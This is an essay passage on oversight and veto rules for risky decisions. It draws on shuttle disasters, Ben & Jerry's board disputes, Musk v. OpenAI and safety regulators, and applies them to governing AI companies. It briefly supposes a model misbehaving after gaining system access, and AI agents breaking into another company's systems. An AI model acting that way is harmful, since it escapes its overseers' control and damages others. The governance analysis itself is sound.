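Suppose a trustee would pass 20 per cent of bad proposals and 90 per cent of good ones, but has time to study only half of them before their planned dates. The two rules then have these results:

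| Rule | Bad proposals that go ahead on schedule | Good proposals that go ahead on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing proceeds without her approval | 10% | 45% |
| It proceeds unless she objects | 60% | 95% |

The approval rule stops far more bad proposals, but it also holds up half of the good ones just because she is busy. Managers will want a deadline after which her silence counts as approval, which would turn the approval rule into a veto rule. American drug law uses both rules. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it.

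The two rules also give managers different incentives for sharing information. Managers who need approval benefit from submitting a complete file early, since an unanswered question delays them. Managers who only need to avoid an objection benefit from submitting the file late and making it hard to read.

### The launch of Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Rubber rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rubber too stiff to hold back the hot gas. They wanted to wait until the seals were at least 12°C, their temperature at the coldest previous launch, but the forecast was for a night well below freezing.

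Thiokol nominally had something close to a veto, because a senior NASA engineer on the call said he wouldn't launch against its advice. But NASA managers attacked the evidence. The worst leak past the seals had come on the coldest flight, but another had occurred on a warm day, so the engineers couldn't prove that cold was the cause. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. About half an hour later, four of them overruled their engineers and recommended launching.

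Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, later testified that the burden of proof had been reversed. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that night they had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. When the evidence is incomplete, the first standard leads to a delay and the second to a launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members.

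In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. NASA and Thiokol had repeatedly seen damaged seals on shuttles that returned safely, and had come to treat some damage as acceptable, partly because each joint had a second seal as a backup. Changing that judgement seemed to require strong data. On her account, the burden of proof had shifted well before the final meeting, so giving the engineers a firmer veto that night might not have been enough without a rule to delay the launch when in doubt.

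The people on the call settled the objection among themselves. Some of NASA's most senior launch officials, who had the final say, never heard about it and knew only that Thiokol had approved the launch.

### Columbia and the attempted repair

After the accident, NASA set up a new safety office at its headquarters. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell from *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers again had to prove that a situation was unsafe. On February 1, the damaged wing failed during re-entry, and seven more astronauts died.

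Foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster on a flight the previous October. NASA had classed earlier foam losses from that spot as "in-flight anomalies", which triggered a formal review. After the October strike, managers instead assigned the problem to the tank's engineers as an ordinary task, and its deadline slipped until after *Columbia*'s flight. This classification kept the problem out of the review where someone could have raised a safety objection, so nobody had to overrule one.

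The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would control the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also verify that the shuttle was ready to launch and decide what counted as an anomaly, which would have let it see problems that managers preferred to call routine. The board also criticised the safety organisation that NASA had built after *Challenger*, in which many safety staff were still funded by the programmes they were supposed to check.

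NASA created the authority under its chief engineer, but within about two years replaced it with a system that ran largely through the directors of its field centres. By June 2006 the shuttle had flown once since the accident, and its tank had shed another large piece of foam. At the review before the next flight, the chief engineer and the chief safety officer recommended waiting for a redesign of some of the remaining foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. The two officials did not try to stop him, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The shuttle returned safely.

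The repair had worked in one respect, since the objection now reached the person in charge and he had to answer it openly. But the shuttle flew on the planned mission with the foam unchanged. The safe landing doesn't settle who was right, because a flight with a substantial chance of disaster will usually succeed. The shuttle flew 22 missions after *Columbia* without losing another crew, but NASA had also changed the tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so we can't tell how much of that record is due to the new lines of authority.

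### Who decides what needs approval

An AI company could undermine a veto in the same way as the managers who reclassified the foam. Suppose a trustee would refuse 80 of 100 dangerous plans if she saw them all. If managers label a random half of the plans as routine, so that she never sees them, she stops 40. If they instead label 50 plans that they correctly expect her to refuse, she stops only 30. Her legal power over the plans she sees is the same in all three cases.

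The labels can be fairly innocent. A committee might have to approve a "new model" but not an "update", or a "release" but not a "preview" for selected customers. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI doesn't publish how it interprets "safety and security" decisions, and this makes that complaint more serious than it may sound.

A company could instead define the trigger by something measurable, such as a score on a hacking test or the number of people who will get access. This leaves managers less room for interpretation, but they can stay just below a threshold or split a large step into several small ones. Someone outside management therefore also needs the right to call in a decision that the definition missed. That person can use this right only if they hear about the decision, so they depend on the independent information that embedded evaluators are trying to get.

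### Releases, training runs and internal use

A scheduled release leaves time for a veto. The company chooses the date, the model can be reviewed before the public gets it, and a delay of a few weeks usually does no irreversible harm. An approval rule suits this decision well, provided that the reviewer gets the evidence early and that an announced launch date doesn't shift the burden of proof onto her, as the launch schedule did to Thiokol's engineers.

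Some models can also be withdrawn after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do this, as Anthropic did with Fable, although it can't undo what people have already done with the model. If the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, it can't get them back, so a veto is useful only before publication. A right to object would be nearly useless if it expired before the committee had finished reading.

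A training run is harder to control because the danger may appear halfway through, when nobody has scheduled a decision. Internal use raises the same problem, since a model may already have access to important systems when it first misbehaves. A veto works only if people can notice the problem, reach a decision and carry it out before serious harm occurs. If agents can break into another company's systems within an hour, a committee that needs two days to meet can only investigate afterwards, even if someone alerts it in the first minute.

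One way around this is to decide earlier. A committee could approve a training run before it starts, on conditions that include limits on internet access and specific test results that would end the run. It could also approve only two weeks at a time, so that the run stops unless the committee renews its permission, though this would interrupt some harmless training. These measures work only for dangers that the committee foresaw when it wrote the conditions, or that develop slowly enough to show up before a renewal.

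For faster dangers, someone on duty has to be able to stop the run without asking permission, just as Air Force personnel must step in when they see a colleague mishandle a weapon. Technology can help carry out the stop, and OpenAI has built a central system for halting its models. But the people close enough to act within minutes will nearly always be the company's own employees, who may share the managers' aims or fear for their jobs. An outside committee is more likely to want something different from the managers, but it will usually be slower.

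A company could combine the two by letting any employee on duty pause a run and requiring the committee's approval to restart it. The employee would need only a reasonable suspicion, and the committee could examine the evidence while the run was paused. False alarms would waste expensive computing time, though a paused run can normally continue from a saved copy. The arrangement still depends on somebody being worried enough to pause the run, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI's own investigators were not.

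## Whether the decision can be enforced

If an employee pauses a dangerous training run, someone with more power can restart it. Similarly, if a committee refuses a release, the managers may go ahead anyway, get someone to overturn the refusal, or replace the committee's members and ask again. In the earlier example, three of the trustee's 15 timely refusals failed in such ways.

A contract can give someone the right to decide, but that right is worth little if the company's managers can dismiss her for using it, so she also needs security of office. If the company breaks its promise, she needs standing, the legal right to bring a claim before a court. She can have any of these three without the others.

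The trustee may also lose to staff, investors or suppliers who have no legal right to overrule her, as OpenAI's directors did after they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Staff can also protect her decision to reject a model if enough engineers would rather resign than release it.

Even a trustee who can sue may not deter the company. Suppose the company would gain $500 million by ignoring her, and she would have a 40 per cent chance of winning $1 billion in court. The expected cost of ignoring her is $400 million, so the company would still expect to come out $100 million ahead. An injunction, a court order forbidding the release, would protect the public better because damages can't undo a disaster. But she would have to get it in the days or weeks before the release.

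### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

The British AI company DeepMind spent years trying to get more independence from Google, which bought it in 2014. Its founders reportedly suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google reportedly replied that this made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind.

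Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021. A partial spin-out had been another option. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The board might sometimes object to a project, but DeepMind had gained no right it could enforce against Google if Alphabet disagreed. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group.

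DeepMind's founders sought independence from their parent company after it had bought DeepMind, whereas the owners of Ben & Jerry's, an American ice-cream maker, negotiated for independence before they sold.

### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes as well as to sell ice cream. Unilever, a consumer-goods company, bought it in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board. Fried and Reiter describe 11 seats, two held by Unilever's appointees and nine by independent directors. The independent directors elected their own successors, and nobody could remove one unless a majority of them asked for it.

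The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could block the chief executive's plans for marketing, new products or use of the trademark if it reasonably found them inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all employees ultimately reported.

Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, thought the board's permanence set the deal apart. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing that gives the directors' side. The board and Unilever kept their disagreements private for two decades. The board says it blocked the chief executive's 2008 proposal to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

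The public conflict began over the licence of Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman who had made and sold the ice cream since the late 1980s, in Israel and in territories it occupies. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence at the end of 2022, saying that sales in the occupied territories were inconsistent with its values. Fried and Reiter write that the board acted over Unilever's objections, but the directors claim in their filing that Unilever supported the decision at first.

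The announcement also promised that the company would "stay in Israel through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added that promise against the board's wishes, and the board could only disown it in a statement to NBC News. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law prevents a company from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements, so the board could probably achieve its aim only by leaving Israel altogether.

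Zinger sued. In June 2022, six months before his licence was due to expire, Unilever settled by transferring to him the rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had tried to end his sales in the territories, but he no longer needed anyone to renew his licence.

The directors sued Unilever in July, after the transfer had gone through. They settled in December, so no court made a final ruling on whether Unilever had broken the merger agreement. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority, buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. Unilever could reject her choices on reasonable grounds. It rejected the first two, and an arbitrator agreed with Unilever in March 2024.

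The directors sued again that November, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and censoring statements about Gaza. They later alleged that it had also suppressed criticism of President Trump and ousted a chief executive who supported their activism. Unilever denied censoring them and said the chief executive had resigned.

In June 2025, Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity it had been giving about $5 million a year. Unilever said the trustees had resisted an audit. A year later the foundation was still warning that it might not be able to continue, although Harvey (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* that the new owner called itself "firmly committed" to providing the money.

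That owner was The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which Unilever spun off in December 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which immediately made Mittal and two others ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the company's two appointees on the board. Unilever had promised not to remove independent directors against their colleagues' wishes, but Magnum achieved much the same result by changing who could serve.

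On August 21, 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) explains that neither the independent directors nor the foundation had a right to sue on the company's behalf. The directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over missed payments.

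Inklebarger (2026), in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, quotes Judge Castel as accepting that the terms giving Ben & Jerry's board authority were "in tension" with those limiting its power to sue. The directors had argued that their rights would be illusory if they had to rely on Unilever to police itself. The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to an injunction against breaches, but under this ruling the independent directors can't ask for one in the company's name. That seems to leave the decision to sue the parent company with people it appoints.

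Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the company had added the directors improperly, but a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. Mirza (2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*) reports that the new directors have experience in areas including civil rights, environmental justice and free speech. They may care about the social mission as much as the old directors did, but they got their seats from the company they are supposed to check.

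Magnum has since accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. If Magnum is right about her conduct, it had a reason to want her gone that was unrelated to her politics. But the nine-year limit also removed two of her colleagues.

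### Whether guardians do too much or too little

Fried and Reiter accept the usual criticism that mission guardians may do too little, by giving way to investors, founders and employees with shares. They also warn that guardians may do too much and cause what they call "double trouble", imposing large costs on investors while setting back their own mission. They find this at OpenAI in 2023 and at Ben & Jerry's.

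The paper discloses that Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The paper's evidence is thin, because only two companies have had guardians whom investors supposedly couldn't remove. Even if only 22 per cent of such companies would eventually have a crisis, there would be about a one in twenty chance that the first two both would. Ben & Jerry's also went two decades without an open conflict. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere, perhaps indefinitely.

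Their cases exclude Bosch and Patagonia because these companies have no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the missions of their controlling entities fit well with making money. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of severe conflicts between investors and a mission, but they also leave out companies where a similar structure may have prevented such conflicts.

The harm to Unilever's investors is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter say that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results that week, and they cite a news report whose headline attributes the fall to commodity prices. They also mention the chief executive's later departure, but the headline of their source gives other causes, including a failed takeover bid. The boycott did cost Unilever something, since at least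 half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities.

The other half of "double trouble" is that the guardians achieved the opposite of what they wanted. This may be evidence of weak enforcement rather than bad judgement. If Unilever had been unable to transfer the rights to Zinger, his licence would have expired and the directors would probably have achieved at least part of their aim, though investors would still have had reason to complain.

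A refusal can also be the right decision even if someone later reverses it. Suppose that a refusal advances the mission by *G* if it holds and sets it back by *L* if it is reversed. Refusing is worthwhile when the chance that the refusal holds is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is a quarter of *G*, that threshold is 20 per cent. A guardian whose refusals hold 40 per cent of the time would then be right to refuse, even though her refusals would set the mission back three times out of five.

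Fried and Reiter reply in a footnote that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. This is somewhat plausible, because the directors knew that Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled operations. Fried and Reiter also doubt that the board had the authority to make the decision. The company's mission had historically focused on matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and ingredients, and its charter described the mission as "nonpartisan". On that view, Unilever was right to reverse the decision. The directors believed they were carrying out their responsibility for the social mission, and the 2022 settlement did not resolve whether they had the authority.

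The right safeguard for an AI company depends on which interpretation is correct. If guardians tend to judge badly, investors should be able to remove them, which is roughly what Anthropic's shareholder override allows. But if guardians tend to lose because their rights are weak, making them easier to remove would make the problem worse. We can't tell from one case which problem is more common, and Ben & Jerry's may have had both.

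Magnum's removal of the directors complicates the argument further. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the directors could do whatever they wanted and "couldn’t easily be removed". By then, Magnum had already forced them out by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter answer that the change may be illegal, and that everyone had treated the directors as unaccountable for more than four years. But if the courts uphold the change, investors always had a way to remove the directors, and OpenAI becomes the only example of guardians whom investors couldn't remove.

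Harm to investors is also a poor guide to whether a guardian of AI safety has done too much. A refusal that costs shareholders $10 billion could be well worth it if it prevents a catastrophe. Fried and Reiter don't claim to know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society.

### Who can sue over a public benefit

Ben & Jerry's directors at least had a contract, whereas a person whom a new AI model might endanger usually has no agreement with the company that could limit the model's release. That person might hope to rely on the public purpose in the company's charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are Delaware public benefit corporations, so they must balance that purpose with other interests.

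Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, even if they make up less than 2 per cent. The difference is enormous for a large company:

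| Value of the company | Shares needed if unlisted | Shares needed if listed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $2 million |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $2 million |

A stock market listing therefore makes it much easier for shareholders to sue. A few wealthy people who worry about AI could buy enough shares in a listed company to reach the minimum holding, though they would also have to meet the usual rules for shareholder lawsuits.

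They would then probably lose, because a court will accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve of it. Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, a director who has no conflict but fails to strike the balance has not acted in bad faith or breached the duty of loyalty. This makes it easier for the company to protect directors from paying damages.

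As under Anthropic's trust agreement, most shareholders also have little reason to sue over a profitable risk. The balance includes shareholders' financial interests, so they could equally sue if they think the directors have been too cautious.

Members of the public whom the company endangers can't use this law. Under it, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. The company must report on its public benefit to its shareholders at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its own rules require it.

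People harmed by a model may have claims under ordinary liability law. Gioino mentions several wrongful-death lawsuits in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. The prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful, but such a case begins after someone has been hurt. The court then decides who is responsible for the injury and doesn't review how the directors balanced safety against profit.

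One argument for limiting who can sue is that if anyone could challenge any release, a company's opponents could keep it in court for years, and its competitors would have a motive to join in. The owner of a competitor brought the best-known lawsuit over OpenAI's mission.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its early years. He later started a rival AI company. In 2024, he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the mission he had paid for, and of enriching themselves unjustly. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

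OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026). The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late.

Elon Musk had three years to bring his claims against OpenAI. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The jury's role was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it.

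The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so they didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Microsoft had helped. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they never reached OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested the appeal might be difficult.

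A time limit on lawsuits is reasonable because people eventually need to know that past transactions will stand, but it works badly when a company may abandon its mission gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 and kept it under the nonprofit's control. A donor who sued at once might have struggled to show that anything had gone wrong, but waiting for clearer evidence risked missing the deadline. A private party who wants to enforce a charitable purpose should probably object at the first change of structure, before knowing whether it will do any harm.

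The case also took 21 months, from Musk's filing in August 2024 to the verdict. In the meantime, OpenAI had restructured again, turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. If Musk had won everything he asked for, the court would have had to take apart a company that investors, employees and customers had relied on for years. The same delay would make a lawsuit useless against a single dangerous release unless a judge blocked the release while the case continued.

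Few donors could have paid for a case like this, and those who can may have their own reasons to sue. Musk's business would have benefited from damage to OpenAI whether or not the lawsuit made AI safer, so a wealthy rival is an unreliable protector of the public even if his claims are true. State attorneys general can also enforce a charity's purpose, without having donated to it, but members of the public usually can't force them to act. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reached their own agreements with OpenAI in October 2025.

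## Independent safety regulators and the power to refuse

An attorney general usually steps in after a company has broken the law. A safety regulator with licensing powers can refuse permission beforehand, without having a contract with the company or owning shares in it. But governments have often given these powers to bodies that also had the job of helping the industry grow. The United States, Britain and Japan have all separated the two jobs, usually after a disaster.

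### American nuclear power

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and also decide whether the stations were safe enough to license. By the early 1970s, many critics thought that promoting nuclear power was distorting the AEC's safety decisions. The worst dispute was about emergency cooling systems, which were meant to flood a reactor's core with water if a pipe broke. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the AEC's own staff and from national laboratories said they doubted the agency had enough evidence that these systems would work.

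Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. Licensing and inspection went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Promotion and research went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff and rules, and its first chairman had been an AEC commissioner.

In September 1974 the AEC ordered 21 reactors to shut down for inspection after operators found cracks in pipes. A few months later, within weeks of opening, the NRC issued a similar order for 23 reactors. The AEC was therefore already willing to order expensive shutdowns, at least when the evidence was a visible crack. But it knew by then that Congress was about to abolish it for being too lenient, which may have made it stricter.

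In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and its operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had not made sure other operators learned from it. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the promotional outlook of the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), still influenced the NRC.

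American reactors did become more reliable over the next two decades, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. But the NRC had rewritten many of its rules after the accident at Three Mile Island, and the industry had set up its own inspection body because another meltdown anywhere could have ruined every operator. The improvement followed the accident much more closely than it followed the 1975 move to a separate regulator.

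### Britain's offshore platforms

On July 6, 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that another shift had removed its safety valve. The explosions and fire killed 167 people. Britain's Department of Energy inspected platforms, but it also wanted companies to produce oil, which brought the government a lot of tax revenue. One of its inspectors had visited Piper Alpha weeks before the disaster. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, called the department's inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use".

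In 1991 the government followed Cullen's recommendation and moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which already regulated most workplaces on land. Safety staff from the old department moved too. The new regulator had more money and could draw on specialists who had worked on other dangerous industries, such as chemical manufacturing.

Since 1992, regulations have required each operator to write a safety case, a structured argument that it has found the major hazards and controlled them. An operator can't run an installation unless the regulator has accepted its safety case. This kind of approval rule makes managers want to submit a complete file early.

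The number of large oil and gas leaks fell considerably after the mid-1990s, and Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since. But consistent records of leaks begin only in October 1992, so nobody can compare later leaks with those under the Department of Energy. In 1989, before it lost responsibility for offshore safety, that department required companies to fit emergency valves on pipelines leading to platforms, because oil and gas from pipelines had fed the Piper Alpha fire. Public attention was evidently enough to change some decisions without a new regulator. The new regulator also had failures. Its 2007 review of nearly 100 installations found serious weaknesses in how companies maintained safety equipment.

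### The American offshore regulator

The Minerals Management Service leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, approved their wells and inspected their rigs. Some of its inspectors in Louisiana had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from the industry. One had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there.

The *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers, and oil leaked from the well for 87 days. Four days before the explosion, BP submitted a revised plan for temporarily closing the well, which involved replacing heavy drilling fluid with seawater before setting a second cement plug. The regulator approved the plan the same day. The agency's rules didn't require the pressure test that the crew later misread. A regulator with no interest in revenue might also have approved the plan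 if it had the same rules and expertise.

The Department of the Interior moved revenue collection to a separate office in 2010 and split the rest of the agency in 2011. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over inspections and well permits. During the same period, the government suspended deepwater drilling for several months, tightened its rules on well design and hired more inspectors, so any of these changes could explain why companies waited longer for permits.

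There's little evidence that the split itself made drilling safer. The Gulf had several losses of well control a year both before and after it, which is too few to show a clear trend. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses. The safety bureau was still using investigation and enforcement policies from before the disaster. Both bureaus answer to the same secretary of the interior, so a secretary who wants more drilling can pressure either.

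### Japan and the Tsuruga 2 reactor

Before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry found that the regulator and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site's ground level could cut off all the plant's electricity. The regulator had not made the company fix this.

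The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the old agency in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. Most of its first staff came from the old agency, but the law restricted their return to ministries that promote nuclear power, so they had less reason to please a future employer. In 2013 the authority introduced much stricter rules on earthquakes and tsunamis and applied them to existing reactors, which the old agency had no power to do.

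Japan Atomic Power applied in 2015 to restart Tsuruga 2, a reactor idle since 2011. The rules forbid important reactor buildings above an active fault, roughly one that may have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. The authority's geologists were worried about a fault near the reactor. During the review, they discovered that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its documents without explaining the changes. The authority suspended the review twice and made the company correct its application.

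In November 2024 the authority refused permission for the first time under the 2013 rules, because the company had failed to rule out either that the fault was active or that it ran under the reactor. The authority had not proved either possibility and did not need to. The engineers who opposed launching *Challenger*, by contrast, had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe.

This is the clearest refusal in the four cases, though it's harder to say how much of it came from moving the decision to an independent regulator. Experts working for the old regulator had already warned in April 2012 that there might be an active fault under the reactor, and after the shock of Fukushima the old regulator might also have refused. But by 2024 the pressure on the authority to refuse had weakened, and the government again wanted more nuclear power. A regulator inside the economy ministry might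 well have found a way to approve the restart.

Counting only the one refusal also understates the effect of the new rules. By the end of 2025 the authority had cleared 18 reactors, and 14 of them had restarted. Companies had permanently closed 11 others, not counting the ten at the two Fukushima plants, often because upgrading old reactors would have cost too much. Those closures resemble the bills that Congress drops because it expects a veto.

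### Why accident rates settle so little

Three of these reforms followed disasters, and a long period without another disaster is likely even if nothing improves. An industry with a 2 per cent chance of a disaster each year has about a 67 per cent chance of going 20 years without one. A government that reorganised its regulator after the last disaster could easily credit the reorganisation for those 20 years.

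Decisions are better evidence, especially when the regulator refuses something that officials with a promotional role wanted. Tsuruga 2 comes close to that. In Britain, requiring approval of a safety case probably changed what companies did, but the requirement and the new regulator arrived within about two years of each other. In the other two cases, the move alone seems to have changed rather little.

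### How regulators come to serve the industry

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five companies $100 million and be worth $3 to each of 300 million people. The total benefit would be $900 million and the total cost $500 million, but each company can afford a team of lobbyists to oppose the rule, while hardly anyone will write a letter supporting it for the sake of $3.

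An industry can capture its regulator without bribery. Regulators often need a company's engineers to explain how a new design works, as the American aviation regulator did with Boeing, and people with the right skills may hope to work for the industry later. Japan's authority still depends on companies for most of its geological data. In January 2026, after a tip-off led the authority to ask questions, another company, Chubu Electric, admitted that it might have chosen earthquake data misleadingly for its Hamaoka reactors.

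An independent regulator with a strong legal right to refuse may decide not to use it. In late 2001, more than 25 years after Congress took the job of promoting nuclear power away from the regulator, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor by December 31 to look for cracks. Its owner wanted to wait until a planned shutdown in the spring, and the two sides agreed to let it run until February 16. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through its thick steel lid, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressurised coolant. The NRC's inspector general found that a desire to spare the company money had largely driven the compromise, though the commission's chairman disputed this.

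"Capture" also covers overly strict rules that favour established companies. If safety paperwork costs every company $20 million a year, that is 0.04 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 40 per cent for one with revenue of $50 million. The large company might support the rule because it keeps out competitors.

### The dispute over nuclear licensing

Many people think the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is too cautious. Of the reactors whose builders first applied to the NRC after 1975, none began operating until Vogtle 3 in Georgia in 2023. The American company NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing its small reactor design for approval.

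The NRC rarely refuses a licence outright. In 1984 one of its licensing boards denied an operating licence to the almost finished Byron plant in Illinois because of doubts about the construction work. The plant's owner appealed and got the licence within about a year. In 2022 the NRC rejected an application from Oklo, a start-up, for lack of information. Critics worry more about how long its reviews take, how much they cost, and the plants that nobody proposes as a result.

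The regulator can't be the only reason that building slowed. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew much more slowly and interest rates rose, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced part of the rise in American building costs to safety requirements, but also found that workers had become less productive and that much of the extra money went on engineering and supervision. These causes overlap, since a rule that changes halfway through construction can leave workers waiting for new drawings.

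A regulator has reason to be too cautious even if the industry has no influence on it. Officials who license a plant that melts down will face an inquiry, but nobody can name the people who die from coal smoke because a safe plant was delayed. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices after Japan's nuclear shutdown led to more than a thousand additional deaths in cold weather, because people used less heating. The regulator's rules were only part of the cause, since courts, local governments and politicians also helped keep the reactors closed, but the estimate shows how large the harm from refusing can be.

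In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The next month he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. A deadline may be a sensible response to excessive delay, but commissioners who can lose their jobs over a decision the president dislikes are not very independent.

### Laws that apply to frontier AI

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires companies to get a licence before training or releasing a frontier model.

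| Law or power | What it can do before release | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Make large developers publish a safety policy and risk information | Fine a company up to $1 million for each violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Make large developers publish a safety policy | Fine a company up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
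| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Require risk assessment and notice of the most capable models | Test a model, demand changes, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company |
| US federal government | Test models by agreement, and control exports | Use export controls to cut off foreign users |

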